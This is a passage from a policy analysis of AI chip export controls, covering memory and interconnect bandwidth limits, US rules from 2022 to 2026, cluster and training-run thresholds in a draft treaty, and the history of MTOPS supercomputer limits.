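In long conversations, reading the caches is the tighter limit for all three chips, and the H20 is ahead of the H100 again. With caches a tenth of that size, arithmetic speed limits the H20 to 2,100 tokens a second, while the H100 reaches about 13,400. Chips read a user's question much faster than they write the answer, because they can process all the words of the question in one pass through the weights. The H100 is far better than the H20 at reading the question.

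The weights of a mixture-of-experts model are split into blocks, called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. If a 70-gigabyte model uses a tenth of its weights for each token, the H20's limit for one user rises to about 570 tokens a second. But different users need different experts, so each read from memory serves fewer users and batching saves less bandwidth.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates in *The H20 Problem* that the H20 is 20% faster than the H100 at running models. That matches the difference in memory speed between the two chips, so the estimate holds when memory is the bottleneck and overstates the H20's advantage when it isn't. The H200 is a clearer case for measuring memory speed, because its TPP is practically the same as the H100's but its memory is 43% faster. A limit on TPP could not separate them.

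Whether a control list should include memory bandwidth and interconnect limits depends on which uses of the chips it is meant to restrict. IFP argues that running models has become part of developing them, because developers use finished models to write training data and have models practise tasks repeatedly in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). If so, even a list aimed only at training has to consider memory.

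### Links between chips, and the A800 and H800

Chips depend on one another much more in training. Each chip processes its own share of the data and calculates how the weights should change, then all the chips must average their changes before the next step. When a model is too big for one chip, developers also split its layers across several, and these chips swap partial results many times within each step. Nvidia's fastest links join the chips inside a server or a rack, and slower network cables join the racks.

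For a model with 70 billion weights, the weight changes that chips exchange take up about 140 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers. In a common averaging method, each chip sends about twice that, or 280 gigabytes. The H100's links carry 450 gigabytes a second each way (900 in total), so the exchange takes about 0.6 seconds. At 200 gigabytes a second each way, it takes 1.4 seconds.

The first version of 3A090 relied on this difference. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), it applied to chips that could transfer at least 600 gigabytes a second, counting both directions over all inputs and outputs except traffic to volatile memory (memory that loses its contents without power, such as DRAM). A chip also had to be fast enough at arithmetic. Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both conditions. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for China, which were as fast as the originals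 at AI arithmetic but had links of 400 gigabytes a second. An ordinary server connection adds at most 128 more, so they stayed under 600.

The H800's slower links reduce a developer's speed more when the chips have to exchange data more often. If the arithmetic in each step takes ten seconds, a step takes 11.4 seconds on the H800 and 10.6 on the H100, so the developer loses about 7% of the H100's speed. If the arithmetic takes one second, the loss is about a third. Developers can avoid much of the loss by choosing larger steps and having the chips compute while they exchange data.

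The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that chips below its limits could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to CSET. In October 2023 it announced that it was removing the interconnect condition, citing public comments, recent technology and its own review of the rule's effects on security. Officials told Export Compliance Daily that the new limits drew a "bright line". By then, the H800 had been on sale for nearly seven months. IFP writes that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models largely on Nvidia chips, the vast majority of them H800s and H20s.

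The rule failed more because it joined its two conditions with "and" than because it used interconnect as a criterion. A chip had to meet both conditions to be listed, so Nvidia could avoid the control by reducing whichever property its customers would miss least. If the drafters had used "or", slower links would not have taken the H800 off the list, but the list would also have included chips with fast links and very little computing power. That problem came up again with the next set of limits.

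### Controlling the memory itself

In December 2024 the Bureau listed high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as a product in its own right. HBM is a stack of DRAM chips that sits beside the processor, and the H100 has five such stacks. The new paragraph, 3A090.c, covers any stack with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025).

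Each of the H100's memory stacks delivers 670 gigabytes a second from roughly 110 square millimetres, a density of about 6 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, so the threshold is well below the density of the memory that AI chips use. Dividing by area serves the same purpose as it does in performance density. The entry is also easy to apply, since few ordinary products need HBM and a buyer can't do much with a stack sold on its own except build a processor around it.

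IFP points out that the Bureau controlled HBM sold on its own but not chips that came with HBM already attached, so a Chinese company needed a licence to import the stacks but could import H20s that carried them. IFP suggested either covering any data-centre chip packaged with controlled HBM, which would reuse an existing definition, or adding memory bandwidth to the chip entry, which would give officials a number they could raise or lower. IFP also reports that the plans for the HBM control leaked almost six months early, and that Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply.

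### The April 2025 letters and the 1,400, 1,100 and 1,700 limits

The US government first restricted the H20 by private letter. NVIDIA disclosed in a securities filing that on 9 April 2025 officials told the company it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or combination of the two. The government said it was concerned that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The requirement also covered AMD's MI308, and NVIDIA expected a $5.5 billion charge, according to Fortune (2025).

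*Key Takeaways from New BIS Restrictions on AI Chips to China*, by the law firm Miller & Chevalier, explains that the Bureau can send a company an "is informed" letter, which warns of an unacceptable risk and creates a licence requirement for that company. This is quick because officials don't have to rewrite the control list. But the letter doesn't bind competitors that haven't received one, and nobody else can read the limit it sets.

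Nvidia's filing contained no numbers. The earliest public source for them seems to be a *Financial Times* report from the following week, which Reuters summarised in an article reprinted as The Sun Malaysia's *Intel will need license to export AI chips to Chinese clients*. Intel had told its Chinese customers that it would need a licence for chips that reached any one of these limits:

- 1,400 gigabytes a second of total DRAM bandwidth
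- 1,100 gigabytes a second of input and output bandwidth
- 1,700 gigabytes a second for the two together

These numbers don't fit Nvidia's account very well. Taken literally, that account puts the memory limit at the H20's 4,000 gigabytes a second, nearly three times Intel's figure. Either the companies received different letters or Nvidia described its own loosely. Analysts had to guess the limit, and Reuters reported in May that the investment bank Jefferies put it at 1,700 to 1,800 gigabytes a second, while GF Securities expected Nvidia to make a new chip with about 1,700 (reprinted in Deccan Chronicle as *Nvidia To Launch Cheaper Blackwell AI Chip For China*). Under the limits Intel gave its customers, that chip would need a licence on two counts.

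Congress soon began to treat the limits as settled. John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), wrote to the commerce secretary in August that the Bureau already used interconnect speed and memory bandwidth to control AI chips. In September, Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren put all three limits into an amendment, the *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (Congressional Record, 2025), which would have made chip makers offer their chips to American customers before selling them to China. Khawam (2026) reports in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* that the Senate passed it, but negotiators dropped it from the final defence bill after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it.

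By then the letters had lost much of their force. The government had resumed allowing H20 sales in July 2025 without changing the chip entry. A Security Council committee could not work this way, because every government has to be able to read the limit it is supposed to enforce.

### What the three limits cover

The combined limit of 1,700 gigabytes a second prevents a chip from approaching both separate limits at once. A chip with 1,390 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth and 1,090 of interconnect bandwidth would meet each separate limit, but its total of 2,480 would exceed the combined one. With 1,390 of memory bandwidth, a chip can have no more than about 300 of interconnect bandwidth.

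The limits also reach gaming cards. Nvidia's RTX 5090D, made for China, has 512 memory lines that each carry 28 gigabits a second, for a total of 1,792 gigabytes a second. In spring 2025, the hardware site TechPowerUp relayed Chinese reports that Nvidia had suspended supplies of the card without banning sales, and that the companies that build and sell it had then told their agents to suspend sales. At the time, Nvidia was planning a version with a quarter less bandwidth, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly plans new RTX 5090 DD variant for China*. With 384 lines, that version would reach 1,344 gigabytes a second, 4% under the limit of 1,400. Gamers often run their cards' memory faster than the maker intended, and at 29.2 gigabits a second per line this card would exceed the limit. The 2022 interconnect condition addressed adjustable speeds by covering chips that "are programmable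 to have" the listed speed.

A bigger problem is that the Senate bill joined the bandwidth limits to the rest with "or" and set no minimum for arithmetic. The fastest network switch chips move more than 6,000 gigabytes a second in each direction but do almost no matrix arithmetic. If officials counted their circuits as "digital processing units", all of them would need a licence. Ordinary server CPUs also come close to the 1,700 limit. A CPU with twelve memory channels at 51 gigabytes a second and 128 connection lanes at 8, counting both directions, totals about 1,640, and slightly faster memory would put it over.

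The House Select Committee on the CCP's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), the House version from October 2025, exempted chips that are "not designed or marketed for data centers". This exempts gaming cards but not CPUs or switches, which companies sell for data centres. A minimum TPP would work better. A minimum of 1,000, for example, would exclude the switches and most CPUs but still cover the H20. A maker could respond with a chip of TPP 999 and very fast memory, which a single user could hardly tell from an H20. But the chip could produce only about 890 tokens a second in total for the 70-gigabyte model, against the H20's 2,100, so an operator with many users would have to buy more of them.

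Another bill, the SAFE CHIPS Act, sets much looser limits of 4,100 gigabytes a second for memory, 1,100 for interconnect and 5,000 combined. Tom's Hardware's *Senators lobby for SAFE CHIPS Act* describes it as holding sales at the level of the H20 until 2028. Whether the H20 would pass depends on the definition of interconnect. Its memory and fast links, which carry 900 gigabytes a second, total 4,900, but including its ordinary connection to the rest of the server adds 128 and puts it over the combined limit at 5,028.

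### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security finally published its own bandwidth definitions in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. 3A090 still determines whether a chip needs a licence. Its controls apply to chips above certain thresholds, whereas the new rule eases licence review for chips below its limits. Officials consider exports to China and Macau case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Otherwise they presume denial. Exporters must also meet several other conditions, including a cap on shipments to China and testing of the chips by an independent laboratory.

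The Bureau fitted the numbers to two products, which it names as examples, the H200 and AMD's MI325X. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Washington's new AI accelerator export rules* gives the MI325X a memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s and a TPP of 20,800, less than 1% below the limit. That TPP is based on a 16-bit speed of 1,300 trillion operations a second. At 1,313 trillion the chip would exceed the limit, so rounding on a datasheet could determine whether it qualifies. The H200's TPP is about a quarter below the limit.

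The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, points out in *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* that the government's accompanying tariff announcement covered only these two chips, and takes this as a sign that officials will approve no others. The 25% tariff took effect on the same day as the licensing rule but uses slightly different performance parameters, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). Exporters therefore have to check the same chip against two definitions.

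Adding a memory limit to the rule doesn't make it strict. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates that the maximum allowed exports would raise China's total processing power more than 250% above its projected 2026 level, and its capacity for running models by even more, because of the H200's fast memory.

The definitions are more useful to an international drafter than the numbers. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines the two quantities roughly as follows:

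- **Total DRAM bandwidth** is the rate at which the chip exchanges data with all its DRAM, both HBM inside the package and separate memory chips on the board.
- **Interconnect bandwidth** is the rate over all the chip's inputs and outputs, adding both directions and including the ordinary connection to the server. It leaves out links to other chips in the same package.

When a chip reaches DRAM over a link, exporters may leave that traffic out of the first quantity if they include it in the second. Otherwise, they must include it in the first, wherever the memory is. This prevents both omission and double counting.

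The phrase "inputs and outputs" could be misread, because the wires to separate memory chips are also inputs and outputs of the processor. The 2022 condition excluded traffic to volatile memory, but the 2026 definition does not. Read literally, it might count a gaming card's 1,344 gigabytes a second of memory traffic as interconnect, which would exceed a limit of 1,100. The sensible reading is that this traffic counts only as DRAM bandwidth, but an international entry should state this explicitly.

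### Memory behind a link, and chips without DRAM

The rule for memory reached over a link works only if DRAM bandwidth and interconnect bandwidth both have a limit. The January rule limits DRAM bandwidth to less than 6,500 gigabytes a second but only asks exporters to report interconnect bandwidth. A maker could sell a chip that reads 6,000 gigabytes a second from HBM and another 3,000 from a shared pool of memory elsewhere in the rack. If the exporter counted the pool as interconnect, the chip would stay under the limit, although it could read 9,000 in total. Officials would see the interconnect figure in the application and could still refuse. A government applying a fixed threshold from a UN annex would have no such discretion, so the annex would need a combined limit like the 1,700 in the American bills.

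A limit on DRAM bandwidth does not cover chips that store weights in SRAM, the fast memory that processors normally use for caches. Companies such as Groq and Cerebras have built AI chips that keep whole models in SRAM. A hypothetical chip might have a quarter of a gigabyte of SRAM that it can read at 80,000 gigabytes a second. A buyer would need 280 of these chips to hold the 70-gigabyte model. Together they could produce more than 1,100 tokens a second for a single user, about twenty times the H20's limit, yet each would have a DRAM bandwidth of zero. A performance density threshold may not cover such a chip either, because SRAM, like any extra cache, adds area and lowers the density.

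Counting all SRAM bandwidth would not solve this, because every modern processor, including those in phones, has very fast caches. Drafters could count SRAM only on chips that have a lot of it, perhaps more than 200 megabytes, and count only the part that software can use to hold weights. Some server CPUs already have caches larger than that, so here too the entry would need a minimum TPP.

### Optical links and systems of weaker chips

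The Bureau's definition of interconnect bandwidth works for optical links in most cases because it counts the data that enters and leaves the chip, whether copper wire or glass fibre carries it. The definition becomes ambiguous when a maker puts the device that turns electrical signals into light inside the same package as the processor. If "the chip" means only the processor, its link to that device is inside the package and doesn't count, and the fibre belongs to the other device. The processor's interconnect bandwidth could be close to zero. If "the chip" means the whole package, everything that leaves through the fibre counts. Drafters can remove the ambiguity by measuring bandwidth at the edge of the package.

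Limits on individual chips are weakest against buyers who can connect many of them. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 of its Ascend 910C chips. The system's total processing performance may exceed that of an eight- or 72-chip server built from Nvidia's B30A, a chip that Nvidia planned for China, even though a single B30A has more than twice the processing power of a 910C. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) calls this comparison misleading because buyers can join servers into larger clusters. It argues that what matters is computing power per dollar and how many chips a company can make. The B30A was to have half the performance of Nvidia's flagship B300 at about half the price, and IFP estimates that a training cluster of B30As would cost only about 20% more than an equally powerful cluster of B300s.

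The same is true of memory. Three chips with 1,390 gigabytes a second each would stay under the 1,400 limit, and with 300 gigabytes a second of interconnect each they would stay under the other two limits. With a third of the 70-gigabyte model on each chip, they could read all the weights in about 17 milliseconds. That allows nearly 60 tokens a second for one user, slightly more than the H20, before subtracting the time the chips spend exchanging results. The buyer needs more chips and more electricity to do this. Huawei's customers make a similar tradeoff, since IFP puts the CloudMatrix's processing performance per watt at 2.5 times below that of Nvidia's best Blackwell servers.

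## Limits on clusters, data centres and training runs

A limit on single chips leaves buyers free to connect many weaker chips, as Huawei's customers do. Governments and researchers have therefore proposed thresholds for clusters, which are groups of chips connected to share a job, and for training runs, the long calculations that produce models. Legally, a chip is a good, a cluster is an arrangement of goods, and a training run is a use of them.

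### What a customs officer can check

A customs officer can apply a threshold only to chips. The officer can read the product name on the shipping papers, look up the chip's total processing performance (TPP), and send a sample to a laboratory if something looks wrong. These checks don't work for a cluster, which usually doesn't exist yet when the chips reach the border. A thousand chips can arrive in fifty consignments addressed to a dozen companies and be wired together a year later. The officer can't check a training run either, because it doesn't pass through customs and a chip doesn't reveal what its owner will compute with it.

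To enforce a cluster limit, a government has to make owners report where their chips are and how they are connected, then send inspectors to check the reports on site. A limit on training runs also requires records of the calculation, such as the code, the data and the number of operations, and a way to verify them. Some developers may not have an exact count of operations. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), companies do not necessarily track how much computing their training uses.

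Export law has a partial substitute, the end-use control. Like a catch-all clause, it requires a licence for a chip if the exporter knows the chip will go into a forbidden cluster.

### How buyers get around a chip list

An export list applies to one transfer at a time, so it doesn't limit how much computing power a buyer accumulates. Suppose a company in a restricted country wants as much computing power as 1,000 H100s, a TPP of about 15.8 million. It could buy about 6,700 H20s, each of which is below the limits of 3A090, the American entry for AI chips. It could place small licensed orders through several subsidiaries and pool the chips. It could rent H100s in a third country, so that no chip crosses its border. It could also use chips already inside the country, including those from domestic factories, because an export list doesn't apply to them.

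*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million leading AI chips. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of them to their owners. A new export list would not affect an existing chip until its owner sent it abroad.

Officials can narrow the gap by attaching quantities to licences. Under the US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, exporters using one exemption had to notify the government before any shipment of 3,200,000 TPP or more, about 200 H100s, and each buyer had a yearly maximum, according to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra. For shipments to close allies above a cumulative 253,000,000 TPP, about 16,000 H100s, the buyer had to certify in advance that it would not pass on or rent out the chips outside the allied countries, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The government never enforced the rule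 and withdrew it in November 2026. The January 2026 licensing policy, printed in the Federal Register (2026), caps a company's shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half of what it ships to customers for use in the United States. These conditions limit what sellers deliver, but buyers can still pool their chips afterwards.

### The supercomputer definition of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security addressed clusters in the October 2022 rule that created 3A090. The rule defines a supercomputer as a computing system that can reach at least 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 petaflops in 32-bit arithmetic, within 41,600 cubic feet or less. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second, and 41,600 cubic feet is about the volume of a hall 20 metres square with a 3-metre ceiling. The legal briefing *Expanded Export Controls on Doing Business with China* explains that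 exporters need a licence for any item subject to US export law, even an unlisted one, if they know that someone will use it for a supercomputer in China.

The 41,600-cubic-foot volume is a substitute for measuring the network. Chips in one hall can share short, fast cables, so officials can treat them as one machine without inspecting the connections. But an operator could avoid the threshold by spreading the racks over a bigger building until no space of that volume contained 100 petaflops. A chip designer could similarly lower a chip's performance density by adding idle silicon.

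The number formats cause more trouble, because the definition uses 64-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, while AI developers mostly use shorter formats. The H20 does only about one trillion 64-bit operations a second, so a system would need some 100,000 H20s to reach 100 petaflops. In 32-bit arithmetic, reaching 200 petaflops takes about 2,700 H20s if officials count the matrix units and about 4,500 if they count only the general-purpose cores. Defining the limit in TPP would remove most of this uncertainty, and the Bureau used TPP for its next cluster limit.

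### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until 2026, US export law mostly did not cover renting chips over a network. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a 2009 advisory opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity remotely is not subject to the export rules. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that it could not import.

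The new rule requires a licence to send listed AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or have a parent company headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for "significant" as more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the sum of the ratings of all the chips.

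A total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000 equals about 758 H100s, at 15,824 each. Dividing 12,000,000 by 16 bits gives a peak of 750,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Chips rarely sustain their peak, so this estimate assumes half of it. At that rate, a training run totalling 10²⁴ (a trillion trillion) floating-point operations, or FLOP, would take about a month. The table gives times for three cluster sizes on the same assumption.

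| H100s in the cluster | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15 days | 4 years | 40 years | 400 years |
| 758 | 7 hours | 1 month | 10 months | 8.5 years |
| 10,000 | 34 minutes | 2.3 days | 23 days | 8 months |

A tenant just under the American limit could train a mid-sized model every month but could not finish the largest runs in a useful amount of time.

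An operator could split the chips between buildings, so the rule also adds up the capacity of "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A provider that supplies Chinese customers with 7 million TPP at each of two sites exceeds the limit only if the sites are linked. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the computers that serve such customers from the rest.

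The rule counts by data centre, not by customer, so a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers, 7,000 in total, without any provider reaching the limit. Slow connections between the providers would hamper a single large training run but matter little for running finished models. It is also unclear whether the rule counts several tenants in one building together. The Bureau of Industry and Security's explanation of the rule refers to access for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. A drafter borrowing the idea should specify whether two tenants with 400 H100s each count together.

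Other provisions apply after the sale. Anyone who holds the chips needs a licence before starting to supply a Chinese customer above the threshold, even if they took no part in the original export. Data centres that were already supplying such customers have 90 days to obtain one. The Bureau exempted commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. Officials cannot apply that exemption without knowing what the customer runs, since the same chips could train a language model.

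Even this cluster limit depends on a chip list. The licence requirement applies to items in 3A090 and a companion entry for computers, and the H20 is below 3A090's thresholds. A data centre with 6,000 H20s has more than 14 million TPP but, on a plain reading, contains nothing that needs a licence. A binding international rule would also need a different legal basis. The United States can regulate a data centre in Malaysia because the chips are subject to American law, whereas a Security Council resolution would have to order each government to license the data centres on its own territory.

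### The limit of 16 chips in a draft treaty

The most detailed international definitions are in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. The treaty measures computing speed in H100-equivalents, each equal to 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or a TPP of 15,824. It defines a "covered chip cluster" as a set of connected AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of speed (253,184 TPP) or more memory than 16 H100s (1,280 gigabytes). Two eight-chip H100 servers are exactly at the limit and so are not covered, but adding a third server in the same building would put the owner over the limit.

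The memory test lowers the number of H20s that an owner can keep undeclared from 106 to 13, because each H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory.

Chips count as connected if they are in the same place, if the total bandwidth between separate servers exceeds 25 gigabits a second, or if their owners have networked them to perform workloads together. Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits because internet connections outside data centres are slower than that. At that rate, each chip would take 90 seconds to send the 280 gigabytes needed to average a 70-billion-weight model's updates during training, compared with 0.6 seconds over an H100's own links.

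Physical proximity is a cruder test. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card has a TPP of 5,280, so 48 of them total 253,440, just over the limit. An internet café with 48 such cards could be a covered cluster even if nobody there had ever trained a model. Scher and colleagues rightly argue that few individuals own 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, but cafés and universities are more likely to own that much hardware. They leave defining an AI chip to an annex, and they concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips.

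Governments would have 120 days to move every covered cluster into declared sites and give an international technical body a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and connections. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. The draft also has three limits on training:

- **10²² FLOP:** developers must report any larger run in advance, with all the code and data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
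- **10²³ FLOP:** nobody may use more than this to train further a model that existed before the treaty.
- **10²⁴ FLOP:** nobody may carry out a larger training run, apart from exceptions that the technical body authorises for uses such as medicine.

The strict limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is low. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had exceeded it by mid-2025, and they put the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at 3×10²⁴. They explain that nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and that better methods will let a run of any given size produce a more capable model.

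Their cluster limit is meant to make an illegal run on unmonitored chips impractically slow. They calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, half the time in the table above. They assume 8-bit arithmetic, which runs twice as fast as 16-bit, and their rule counts the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. An 8-bit operation therefore counts in full, whereas TPP gives it half the weight of a 16-bit one. The same run in 16-bit arithmetic would take four years.

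Other proposals set very different thresholds. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁵ FLOP, while Anthony Aguirre and a group led by Andrea Miotti would ban it above 10²⁷ and require licences from 10²⁵. Miotti's group would license clusters from 10¹⁷ operations a second, about 100 H100s, and Aguirre from 10¹⁸, about 1,000. The highest proposed threshold for a training ban is a thousand times the lowest. The choice depends on how soon the drafter expects danger, which can't be determined by measuring chips.

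### Clusters that nobody declares

A limit on clusters is useful only if inspectors can find hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably pick out data centres of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw around 10 megawatts and need cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of their size. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. At 100, the facility fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. They cite a program for classifying satellite images that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below.

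Under the draft treaty's numbers, a data centre too small for satellites to find reliably could still complete a forbidden training run. A hidden site of 5,000 H100s, half the size that satellites find reliably, could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about five days. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10,000-H100 figure for reliable detection comes from a single open-source analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They also think a state that actively conceals its data centres might hide one of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

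They have more confidence in tracking new chips from the factory. One company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced logic chips, and three companies make high-bandwidth memory. Tracking each chip works equally well whether the cluster limit is 10,000 chips or 16. But a tracking system needs a definition of which chips to track, so a control list with a cluster limit still needs a chip entry.

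### Training thresholds in present law

Existing laws use training thresholds to trigger duties, and none of them bans a run for its size. Under an EU AI Act threshold now in force, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and its developer has extra obligations. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP until the government revoked it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the status of both thresholds and of a British scheme that has no statutory force. The United States has other training thresholds, including one in its outbound investment rules and one of 10²⁶ FLOP in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025.

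The United States also tried to control the product of a training run. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Diffusion Rule, added the weights of certain advanced closed models to the control list as entry 4E091. The November 2026 rule deleted the entry. Weights legally count as an item, so they can go on a control list, but they can be sent electronically like an email, and customs officers have no better chance of stopping them.

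### Objections to training thresholds

The most serious objection is that developers can make a model more capable after training it. They can let it reason for longer, have it produce many answers and pick the best, or embed it in software that gives it tools and a lasting memory. Ansari writes that a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass may take only 10²⁴ in one that uses repeated sampling and longer reasoning. On 758 H100s at half speed, the larger training run would take eight and a half years and the smaller one a month. None of the thresholds he reviews covers computing after training.

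A weak model can benefit only so much from extra computing at inference. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that many methods reach a plateau, and that a model of GPT-4's level might make little use of 100,000 times the usual amount. This limit protects training thresholds only until researchers find better methods. The paper suggests keeping the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and adding a lower one, such as 10²⁴, for models trained further to benefit from long reasoning. But *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* reports that this further training can take very little computing. A regulator who looked only at operation counts could therefore miss it, and it might fall below the draft treaty's limit of 10²³ FLOP on later training. Regulators would need inspections to see what the developer did.

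Thresholds also have defenders. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), Pistillo and Villalobos consider model expansion, in which a developer saves computing by growing a small trained model into a larger one. They assume a saving of 20% to 76% and suggest that legal duties could apply to such a developer from 5×10²⁵ FLOP in the United States and 5×10²⁴ in the European Union, half the levels in Executive Order 14110 and the AI Act. Ansari criticises thresholds but keeps them as a first screen for models that deserve closer tests. Scher and colleagues would prefer to regulate what a model can do, but they use thresholds because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training, while anyone can estimate the number of operations. They accept that their approach fails once somebody has trained a model that is dangerous merely to run, and that governments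 would then also have to control its use with more intrusive methods.

This objection is weaker against cluster limits, because a chip that answers questions counts towards 12,000,000 TPP as much as a chip that trains.

Distillation trains a small model on the answers of a large one, giving it much of the large model's ability for a fraction of the computing. If the large model took 10²⁶ FLOP and the small one 10²³, only the large one exceeds the thresholds in European and American law. Distillation does little harm to a regime that catches large models before release, because the threshold still covers the original developer. It does much more harm when the weights of large models are already public. Under the draft treaty, a new small model of 10²³ FLOP would need approval but would not be forbidden, and inspectors would have to notice from its training data that it was distilled.

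Distributed training is the most direct objection to cluster limits. Under the draft treaty, 48 sites with 16 H100s each would be small enough to go undeclared. Together, their 768 chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month, for some $24 million at 2025 prices. Averaging updates across sites after every step would add 90 seconds per step for a 70-billion-weight model. If each site trained alone for 100 steps before averaging, the delay would fall to less than a second per step, but the copies would drift apart and the final model might be worse. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* adds that reinforcement learning needs fewer exchanges between machines than ordinary training.

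The draft by Scher and colleagues anticipates this by treating chips as one cluster if they are networked to work together, however slow the connection, so the 48 sites would be illegal. The memory limit also restricts the size of the model, since each site normally holds a full copy. If training takes ten bytes of memory per weight, 1,280 gigabytes is enough for 128 billion weights. The sites would be hard to detect, however, because each would look like a small office that uses a lot of electricity. The draft asks governments only to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales that might feed such clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten expect low-bandwidth training to make any given threshold harder to maintain over time, as the same computing fits into smaller sites and runs on consumer graphics cards, which their own analysis of enforcement leaves out.

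## Where a threshold can be set: the record of computer export controls

Drafters of a control list have to choose a threshold as well as a property to measure. Supplier states have jointly set a threshold for computing speed once before, for supercomputers. In 1991 the United States and Japan, the main makers of supercomputers, agreed to require security safeguards on exports of any computer above a set speed. Until then they had identified the ten or so fastest models by name. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty states that covers arms and dual-use goods, later had its own speed threshold.

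The limit was set in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Officials calculated a computer's MTOPS from its hardware, mainly the speed of its arithmetic units and the length of the numbers they handled, without running any program. The limit began at 195 MTOPS and rose to 190,000 over eleven years. In 2005 the Wassenaar states stopped using the unit.

### The lower and upper bound

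In 1995 the US government paid for a study of where the limit should be. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, argue that a control on fast computers rests on three premises:

- Some problems of great importance to national security need a fast computer, and people without one can solve them badly or not at all.
- Some countries of concern have the scientists and the military means to work on those problems.
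- Fast computers have features that let governments control who gets them.

A control on fast computers is justified only if some important problem needs one and some country of concern could use one. Even a justified control fails if governments can't control the machines.

The lower bound is the speed of the fastest computer that a country of concern can get regardless of the control, because it is on sale everywhere or because the country already has one. A limit below that speed burdens exporters and makes the rules less credible without keeping the machines from anyone. Goodman and colleagues judged whether a model was controllable from its size, how many units the maker produced, how many firms and dealers sold it, and how easily a buyer could expand it. Nobody can track millions of personal computers sold through countless shops, but it is possible to track a machine that costs more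 than $10 million, exists in tens of copies and needs the maker's engineers to install it. Goodman and colleagues also assumed that a new model stays controllable for no more than two years, and conceded that one year might be more realistic for some workstations.

To find the upper bound, the researchers asked the people who worked on each military application of concern for the slowest computer that would serve, and looked up its rating in MTOPS. Often the deadline determined the answer. A code-breaker who needs a key within 24 hours, for example, needs a computer fast enough to find it in that time. The upper bound is the lowest of these requirements that lies above the lower bound. A higher limit would allow the export of machines fast enough for that application, and a limit above all the requirements would not hinder any of the applications.

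In mid-1995 Goodman and colleagues put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. They found one group of military applications starting at about 7,000 and another, which included battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, at about 10,000. A workable limit therefore lay between 5,000 and 7,000. They expected the lower bound to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997, closing the gap within two years, and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. They recommended a review at least every twelve months.

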